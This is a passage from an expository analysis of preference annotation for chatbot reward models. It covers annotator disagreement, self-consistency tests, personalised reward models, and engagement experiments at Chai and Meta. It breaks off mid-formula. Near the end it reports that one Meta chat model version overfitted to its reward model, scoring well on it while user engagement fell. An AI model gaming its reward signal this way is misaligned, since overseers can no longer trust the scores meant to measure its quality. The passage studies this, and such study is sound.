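In a flipping experiment, researchers know which labels are wrong because they changed them. With real disagreements, someone has to read the contested pairs and work out why annotators chose differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for two public datasets. They traced most of the disagreement to the style of the replies and to requests with more than one reasonable reading. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed collaborative reward modeling.)

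### Finding the contested pairs

The study needed each annotator's label, but dataset makers usually merge the labels before release. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. According to *ResponseRank*, two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. All four could call one reply significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie.

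HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including the contested pairs that NVIDIA left out of its main release. Its annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two scores in a pair as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

A pair has diverging preferences if annotators prefer opposite replies and at least one preference is more than slight. If two people slightly prefer the question about the free Monday and two slightly prefer the plain congratulation, the pair doesn't count, but it would if one of the four found the question significantly better. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverge. Weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both below the 0.489 that NVIDIA got from direct comparisons before filtering.

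Random mistakes can also make pairs look contested, so these shares don't show that tastes differ. Suppose every pair has a clearly better reply and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four annotators would all agree on 66% of pairs, and the other 34% would look contested. With three annotators, only 27% would. Because the share depends on the number of annotators, the two datasets are hard to compare, and the case for real differences in taste depends on what the contested pairs look like.

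### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
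| Both replies refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply went through the considerations in 356 words and the other in 53, so the annotators' choice depended partly on how much they wanted to read. In an underspecified HelpSteer2 task, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described itself in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Annotators chose between two refried bean recipes written in the style of "Jabberwocky" according to their aesthetic taste.

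The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a pair can have several causes. Even if the percentages come from all 100 pairs, each is uncertain by up to ten points, so the difference between the two figures for verbosity may be due to chance.

Assigning causes was somewhat subjective. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

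The conclusion that most disagreement comes from individual preferences has two weaknesses. First, the list covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If they also agreed on many pairs with a large difference in length, length doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Second, the list has no category for annotator mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. The "errors" it includes are mistakes in the replies, which some annotators miss or consider minor. A pair with one careless label will usually contain some difference in style that looks like the cause of the disagreement.

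*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the related objection that many labels express no real preference. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days, they favoured the same reply 68% of the time. Some of the splits in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would probably change if the same annotators judged the pairs again the next week.

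### What ordinary reward models do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's label. The table gives each model's average predicted probability that an annotator would choose the reply the model scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
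|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreement on a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels favoured one reply as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where nobody opposed the majority. It favoured one reply even more strongly when annotators had significant preferences on both sides. A chat model trained on its scores would therefore get about as much reward for satisfying one group of annotators as for satisfying all of them.

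In principle, training on all labels should fix this by shrinking the score gap on contested pairs. Here it shrank the gap on both kinds of pair, so the model became less confident without learning which pairs were contested. An average of 66.3% is reasonable for contested pairs, since a three-to-one split corresponds to 75% and an even split to 50%, but 66.9% seems too low for pairs with agreement. The reward model's failure to tell the two apart can therefore come from underconfidence about pairs with agreement as well as overconfidence about contested ones.

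Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one with a standard prompt, and it picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of those with agreement. They also looked at the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and found six underspecified ones where a chat model had asked the user for clarification. The judge marked that reply down in five of the six. This is a very small sample, but a company should check for this bias before letting a language model judge engagingness, because engaging replies often ask the user a question.

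### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A single score can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the annotators love and half dislike, since both end up in the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a distribution for each reply, in five steps:

1. For each reply, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe how annotators' opinions of it are spread.
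2. It treats the difference between the two replies as normally distributed, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. Here $\rho$ allows for people judging similar replies alike. During training it rises with the share of annotators who called a tie.
3. Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into labels. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, up to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and beyond that is a significant one.
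4. The area under the curve between two cutoffs is the predicted share of annotators who give that label.
5. Training brings the predicted shares close to the actual ones.

Suppose two replies have the same mean. If both standard deviations are 0.3 and $\rho$ is zero, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both standard deviations are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties, 24% of annotators finding reply A significantly better, and 24% finding reply B significantly better. An ordinary reward model would score the two replies equally in both cases.

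To find diverging pairs, the researchers looked for a small difference in means combined with large standard deviations. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-diverging one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 at detecting divergence. The better of the two Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 when the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of divergence. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489. Both gains are about 0.16. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply hardly changed for the model with means and standard deviations but fell about two points for the variant.

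The gain on MultiPref is less impressive than it looks, because an AUROC below 0.5 means the opposite rule would work better than guessing. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 there, so treating a large gap between the replies' scores, rather than a small one, as the sign of divergence would have scored 0.600, nearly as good as the new model. Perhaps annotators disagree most over replies that differ obviously, and reward models also score such replies further apart. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule would bring the ordinary models only to about 0.52, so most of the gain there remains.

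Neither result is good enough for automatic filtering. If the model's divisiveness ratings are roughly normal with equal spread in both groups, then at an AUROC of 0.615, a cutoff that flags about a third of the diverging pairs also flags a fifth of the others. The ratings could still help a company decide which pairs to send to more annotators.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* identifies a mathematical problem with this kind of model. If the only labels say which reply won, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so the data can't determine how large the spread is. Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs avoid this particular problem, since doubling everything would predict fewer ties. The 2026 paper's own solution is to add two labels for single replies, which record whether a reply passes a low threshold $\tau_1$ and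 a high one $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores for the shares of judgements that pass each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

In this example, the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a reply above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4, so opinions of the reply differ far more.

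A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref in this way scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the annotators' vote shares. On PPE Preference, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley-Terry model (58.2% against 59.3%). A DeepSeek language model produced the threshold labels, so the RewardBench gain may come more from that model's knowledge of what makes a good answer than from representing human disagreement more accurately.

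### One standard or many

A company whose annotators disagree about style can write a stricter guideline. The argument for this is that a product needs one standard, and annotators who follow their own tastes produce a mix of standards that nobody chose. The argument against it is that users differ in the same ways as annotators, so a stricter guideline hides those differences from the company without removing them.

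Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, think either prescriptive or descriptive annotation can be right, depending on what the data are for. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey, so disagreement is part of the result and agreement doesn't measure the quality of the data. Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose, which produces labels that neither represent people's views nor apply a consistent rule.

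They tested the difference by having 60 annotators judge whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful. They divided the annotators at random into three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines can evidently produce high agreement even on a very subjective question. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, and the two groups disagreed about mostly the same posts. A company that defines "engaging" in one sentence will probably get its annotators' personal tastes, and may mistake them for its own standard.

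However, the experiment measured only agreement. The second group's high agreement shows that they had stopped using their own judgement, but they may still have held the same range of opinions as the first group.

This suggests sorting the causes of disagreement by whether annotators who understand the guideline would still choose differently when asked for their own preference. If they would, the guideline overrules the cause without removing it.

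Guidelines can remove most errors. For example, if one reply to the woman who quit her job asks how work is going, an annotator who overlooked her news may find it friendly. He will probably change his mind once the guidelines require him to check each reply against the conversation. Guidelines can also remove uncertainty about the task, such as whether "engaging" means likely to get an answer now or to bring the user back tomorrow.

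Guidelines can't tell annotators whether the user behind an ambiguous message is celebrating or frightened. A rule such as "assume good news unless the user sounds worried" makes the labels consistent by choosing one reading, but that reading will be wrong for some users. A rule that favours replies suited to both readings does less harm, though such replies may be blander.

Guidelines on length, format and complexity mostly overrule annotators' preferences. Under NVIDIA's rule, annotators choose the shorter reply in a tie, but people who like longer replies still like them. Taste in humour is hard even to overrule, because annotators told to "prefer the funnier reply" will still disagree about which one is funnier, and a more precise rule will favour formulaic humour. With refusals, however, a company has good reasons to set its own policy on what a character may say, even if many annotators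 would personally allow more.

In Zhang and colleagues' sample, errors and underspecified tasks together affected at most 34% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2. Fixing these problems would probably remove a smaller share of disagreements about engagingness, since more of the choice depends on taste. A company can measure this share by asking annotators, for some pairs, both which reply the guidelines favour and which they would rather receive. If annotators agree on the first question but stay divided on the second, the guidelines have produced agreement despite a difference in taste.

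Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding whose judgement should count for each. This seems right to me for the guidelines, but a chat model still has to combine the dimensions into one reply.

 The harder question is how much users lose when the company settles for one standard.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loss in Malaysia. Twenty participants judged replies to locally relevant prompts. Each prompt had three replies and three judges, who could accept as many replies as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies won majority approval, so picking a single winner would have discarded a reply that most of that prompt's judges accepted.

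That figure is less informative than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, two or more replies would each have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The written justifications, some of which reflect coherent local or cultural viewpoints, are better evidence that the discarded replies had merit. Discarding an acceptable reply does little harm if users also accept the winner, but it does more harm if one group of users dislikes the reply that the other prefers.

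### Modelling individual annotators

The alternative to one standard is a reward model that knows whose preference it is predicting. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this and suggests looking for groups of users with similar tastes. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, nobody gives enough labels to train a separate reward model for each person, so researchers usually train a few shared components and estimate how much weight each person puts on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this before assembling a jury of simulated annotators. Annotator $n$'s score for a reply is

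$$r_n = w_{n1}V_1 + w_{n2}V_2 + \dots + w_{nK}V_K$$

where the $V$s are the shared components and the weights $w$ add up to 1. Suppose one component rewards curiosity about the user and another rewards brevity. The question about the free Monday scores 2 and 0 on them, and the plain congratulation scores 0 and 1. An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the question 1.6 and the congratulation 0.2, and so chooses the question 80% of the time. With the weights reversed, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the question wins 40% of the time. The model needs only a few weights per person, which is realistic for HelpSteer2, where annotators judged about 75 examples each.

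Predicting individuals' judgements has proved difficult so far. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of one person's judgements and has it predict that person's other judgements. With eight examples, it was right 52.5% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 48.3% for a control based on other evaluators. On harmlessness, it did slightly worse than guessing each person's most common label (49.0% against 50.2%, on items where most annotators agreed). In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised replies had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

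*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one reply meets a particular user's criteria and the other is designed to avoid them. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. The models had no information about the user, so they must have relied on qualities that most people like. Human raters also found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful in general, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred replies. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted.

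Personalisation is worthwhile only if it suits more users than always giving the majority's choice. If 73% of users prefer the question about the free Monday, always asking it suits 73% of them. Suppose the company has a clue about each user's taste that is right 65% of the time for both groups. Of the users it identifies as preferring the plain congratulation, only 41% do, so the company should still ask them the question. The clue would have to be right more than 73% of the time to change that. If users split 55 to 45, the same clue would be worth following. Personalisation therefore improves most on a single standard where tastes are nearly evenly divided.

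A company can't tell which case it is in if it has merged its labels or discarded the annotators' identities. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for releasing preference data with each annotator's labels intact, and notes that developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds or training since 2022. Identities can matter even to a company that wants only one chat model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes results showing that a company may need to know which type of user each label came from to find the model with the highest average reward across types. Keeping an anonymous identifier with every label takes almost no extra work, and it lets a company that has chosen one standard for engagingness check later whom that standard leaves out.

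## Annotators who contradict themselves: PRISM and PluriHarms

If a company stores an annotator identifier with every label, it can also check whether each annotator answers the same question the same way twice. Annotators who disagree with each other may still have stable preferences, but an annotator who keeps changing her choice may have no preference for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

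Their argument builds on survey research. Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion but felt obliged to give one. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. This can produce reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating.

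### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. Their main examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In each case below, one person gave the same reply different scores.

| Kind of response | Reply | Scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | A standard greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
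| Opinion constructed on the spot | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The user's own message repeated back | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

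They could think of no preference that would spread a routine greeting across the whole scale. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced one moment and evasive the next. The repeated message was plainly a failure, so whoever gave it 47 probably hadn't read it. The last person seems to have had a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should take political positions. (Most genuine preferences should be steadier than this, but the example comes from a list of contradictions.)

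### Asking again, rewording and reordering

The simplest test is to show an annotator the same item later, without her first answer. If she repeats her choice between two replies only about half the time, she may have no opinion. A second test changes the question's wording but not its meaning, for example from "Is this response helpful?" to "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If her answers change a lot, that suggests she constructed her opinion from the wording. Researchers can also swap the order of the two replies to see whether she tends to choose whichever comes first, and check whether her answers to related items are consistent.

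Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch extreme cases. But an annotator who repeats her choices 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88% on 20 repeats, so she might look like someone flipping a coin. The repeats are more informative when pooled across many annotators to check whether people answer the question consistently.

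An annotator can pass all these tests and still judge the wrong quality. Suppose one annotator takes "engaging" to mean easy to answer and another takes it to mean amusing. Both may repeat their choices perfectly without applying the standard the company intended. Training a personalised reward model on their disagreement, as if it were a difference in taste, would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer guideline could remove.

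To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they read the criterion, and using statistical tests to find items that groups answer differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured. A company could build such items by pairing a good joke that leaves nothing to say with a dull question that anyone could answer. Each annotator's choice would show how they read the criterion.

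### Repeated ratings in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, and had no guidelines on what made a reply good. They rated up to four models' replies to their opening message. In later turns, they rated two replies from the model they had scored highest.

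Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings the same person gave to near-identical items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs (19.9%). In 44 of these, the message, the reply and the model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of the 44 as no real opinion, 14 as constructed opinions, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

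These shares describe only the contradictions, so they don't show how common any of the four categories is among all ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, under "no real opinion", largely because of how they defined that category.

Some of the 44 may be identical replies that a participant scored side by side in one turn, rather than repeats over time. In one, a participant gave thanks for some advice, and the chatbot's reply mentioned investing money. The same person is unlikely to have had that exchange, word for word, in two conversations, so the model probably produced the same text twice in one turn. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, so people may sometimes have left one slider near the middle. The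 greeting has three scores, however, so it probably came up in at least two turns.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which count as inconsistent. They matched these pairs on the user's message, so two different replies to the same message could qualify. PRISM's opening turns alone contain about 42,000 such pairs. In most of the supposed contradictions in this pool, then, the participant probably just liked one reply better than the other.

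### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 requests for harm from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests and showed no replies. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 comparisons. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which request was worse in the other four.

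On the equivalent pairs, annotators' two ratings were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Differences of more than 30 points occurred 5.0% of the time for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but 24.2% of the time for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points worse in 7.9% of comparisons.

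The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, and someone could reasonably find the first more alarming.

The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms is that 240 of the 673 comparisons (35.7%) were inconsistent. This is too high even by the paper's own standards, because it counts every difference of at least 15 points, including about 106 in the direction that the researchers considered correct. Without those, the rate is at most 20%.

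### Removing the less consistent half

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how inconsistency affects the combined labels. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in an equally large random set of her ratings}}$$

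A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

The paper's details support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. To classify each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% is apparently the sum of the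 two. The paper gives no figure for a randomly chosen half, which would probably change some borderline classifications too.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of self-contradiction, because it compares ratings of different requests. Suppose five requests on one theme range from mild to severe. One annotator gives them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both spread their other ratings evenly over the scale, their ratios are about 0.02 and 1.2. The second annotator looks inconsistent because she distinguished degrees of harm.

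This could also explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who scores every request on a theme near 100 has little room to vary their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but the bias may come partly from the measure.

Removing annotators may be the wrong remedy, because about half of the variation in the ratio was between themes and only about a ninth was between annotators. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. A company that finds a lot of inconsistency should therefore look first at the themes it is asking about. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model.

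### Choosing between two replies

How much of this applies to engagingness depends partly on the task. PluriHarms is entirely about harm, and PRISM asked participants to have four of their six conversations about their values or something controversial. Both also used ratings, which can shift while a preference stays the same. An annotator might give the question about the free Monday 80 and the plain congratulation 60 one day, then 55 and 35 three days later. Both ratings fell by 25 points, but she would still choose the same reply.

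Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is more demanding than a choice and adds some noise to each person's ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices for experts' aesthetic judgements. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they chose between pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, so some were harsher than others. These results measure agreement between experts, not self-consistency.

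Rating responses for engagingness also changes which content is trivial. A greeting can affect whether someone starts a conversation with a social chat model, and Meta set a minimum share of opening exchanges for its sample. Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, advise removing greetings from preference data.

Asking people to repeat their choices tests directly whether those choices are stable, but few researchers have published such tests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* appears to be the only work from 2025 or 2026 to report one for pairs of chatbot replies. Participants favoured the same reply again in 68% of comparisons, but there were only 75. They did so 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called the reply much better, and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be chance. Some participants who changed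 their answer may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

Those participants judged answers to their own past questions, so they had better grounds for a preference than a paid annotator reading a stranger's conversation. If slight preferences really are less repeatable, self-consistency should fall as chat models improve and more pairs of answers become close in quality.

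Careless annotators are harder to catch with repeated pairs when attentive annotators also contradict themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that a fully attentive annotator rarely does. Telling someone who is attentive on 90% of pairs from someone who is attentive on 60% takes about 20 repeated pairs if attentive annotators never change their minds, but about 120 if they repeat only 74% of their choices.

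*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an annotator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. But someone choosing at random will pass this check on three-quarters of triples, so it needs many triples to be informative. Someone who always picks the longer reply will also pass every time.

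### Variable choices as weak preferences

One objection is that labels from inconsistent annotators can still be useful, because reward models already allow for variable choices. If an annotator picks the question about the free Monday three times out of four, she has a weak preference for it, and the Bradley-Terry model can learn that probability, even though two of her choices will match only 62.5% of the time. Likewise, we would expect a repeat rate of 68% from annotators who choose their favoured reply 80% of the time, if all their preferences are equally strong.

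Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. But they argue that such a model can't distinguish an annotator with weak preferences from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices follow something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the replies.

The first case does limited harm when annotators choose between two replies. If they have no preference and choose at random, their labels split evenly, and the reward model correctly learns to score the replies equally. The company has still wasted money on those labels and added noise to its data. If annotators habitually pick the first reply, randomising the order turns that habit into noise too.

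Wording is harder to deal with because every annotator in a batch usually sees the same question. A company that uses only one wording will get a similar split each time it repeats the test, and won't learn how much the result depends on the wording. It can find out cheaply by trying a second wording on a few hundred pairs before ordering the first batch.

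## Annotators' preferences compared with users' behaviour: Chai and Meta

Asking annotators the same question twice, or in different words, shows whether their choices are stable, but not whether users will keep talking to a chat model trained on those choices. Vendors pay annotators to read every conversation to the end, whereas users leave when they get bored. Testing whether engagingness labels predict engagement requires experiments on users, and few companies have published any.

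### Labels taken from users' behaviour

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023 it trained reward models without any annotators. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that manual ranking is slow and expensive, and that annotators find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are. They labelled replies by what users did next, using three rules:

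- Continuation: a reply is engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it.
- Retry: a reply is unengaging if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- Rating: the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply is engaging if it got at least a chosen number of stars.

Suppose the woman who quit her job gets six replies from a chatbot and then goes to dinner. With K = 2, the first four replies are labelled engaging and the last two are not, even if the last one was the warmest. Every conversation ends, so each one produces some negative labels, whatever the user's reason for leaving. But the labels cost nothing, and Chai could take them from 50 million partial conversations.

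The reward models were versions of GPT-2 that predicted whether a reply would get a positive label. For each message, a 6-billion-parameter chat model wrote four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chat model stayed the same. The A/B tests, which compare randomly assigned groups of users, are still informative, though both models are small by today's standards.

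With 12 million labelled replies, the continuation rule made conversations 51% longer than without a reward model, and the retry rule made them 21% longer. The rating rule added at most 10%. Ratings are the closest thing in this study to annotators' labels, because users had to state a judgement. But they were also much scarcer, and 84% were four stars, so most provided little information.

Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

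| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may not be. It is unclear why the retry rule kept more users, since it reduced retries no more than the continuation rule did. Perhaps, over a month, users tire of some ways of getting one more message from them, such as ending every reply on a cliffhanger.

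Annotators' labels can therefore predict one kind of engagement but not another. For example, if annotators pick the reply that is easiest to answer, their labels may be good predictors of conversation length but poor predictors of how often users visit the next month.

Behaviour also depends on things other than the reply. When Chai delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. (Irvine and colleagues left placeholders such as "X%" where some of their results should be, so the figures call for some caution.)

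### Meta's tests on users

Meta trained its reward models mainly on annotators' preferences and then tested each new chat model on users. It randomly assigned them to the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups after a week. Nie and colleagues report two measures:

- Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group.
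- Engagement depth is the average total engagement over the week among users who engaged at least once.

They don't specify how long a period is or whether depth is a total of messages, minutes or something else. Both results are relative changes, so if breadth was 10%, a rise of 8.8% would take it to 10.9%.

Depth can fall even if nobody enjoys the new model less. Suppose 100 users each send 50 messages a week, and a better model keeps them all and attracts ten more who send ten messages each. The average falls 7%, to about 46. The two measures therefore need to be read together.

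After the public launch, seven of eight new models improved both measures. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and gained 11.2% in depth. The largest gain in depth, 19.4%, came from a different version. If new versions had been no better than old ones, seven or more successes in eight would happen by chance only 3.5% of the time.

Meta's process therefore worked, but labels were only one part of it. Image generation on request increased breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In another test, Meta trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest model's conversations or those of earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. So a change unrelated to annotators' judgement could have as much effect as a new version.

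Comparisons made before the launch give more direct evidence. Annotators compared each version side by side with the previous one and preferred the new version in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Breadth and depth also rose in small A/B tests of versions 2, 3 and 4, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. It is encouraging that annotators and users favoured the same version each time, but three versions are too few to show how large a gain in engagement to expect from a given preference rate.

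Meta could test its labels more directly. It could generate two replies to a message, send the user one at random, and later ask annotators which they prefer. If users continued the conversation 72% of the time after the reply annotators preferred and 70% of the time after the other, Meta would need about 8,000 conversations in each group to detect the difference (5% significance, 80% power). It could then check whether labels from more consistent annotators better predict whether users continue.

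### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception among the eight, with breadth rising by 0.05% and depth falling by 2.9%. This happened even though the reward model trained on user traffic scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, a figure that had usually been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. The reward model trained on internal traffic scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

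"User traffic" here seems to mean conversations with users, which annotators then judged, so neither figure measures users' behaviour. The report also describes the two figures inconsistently. A caption refers to reward models trained on different traffic, while the main text refers to win rates on different traffic. On either reading, the figure based on real users' conversations was the misleading one.

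Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted to the reward model. The chat model had moved towards replies for which the scores were unreliable. If every comparison had the same score gap, version 12's 70.7% win rate would require a gap of 0.88, more than twice the 0.41 required for the 60% that Meta now considers ideal.

A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Then

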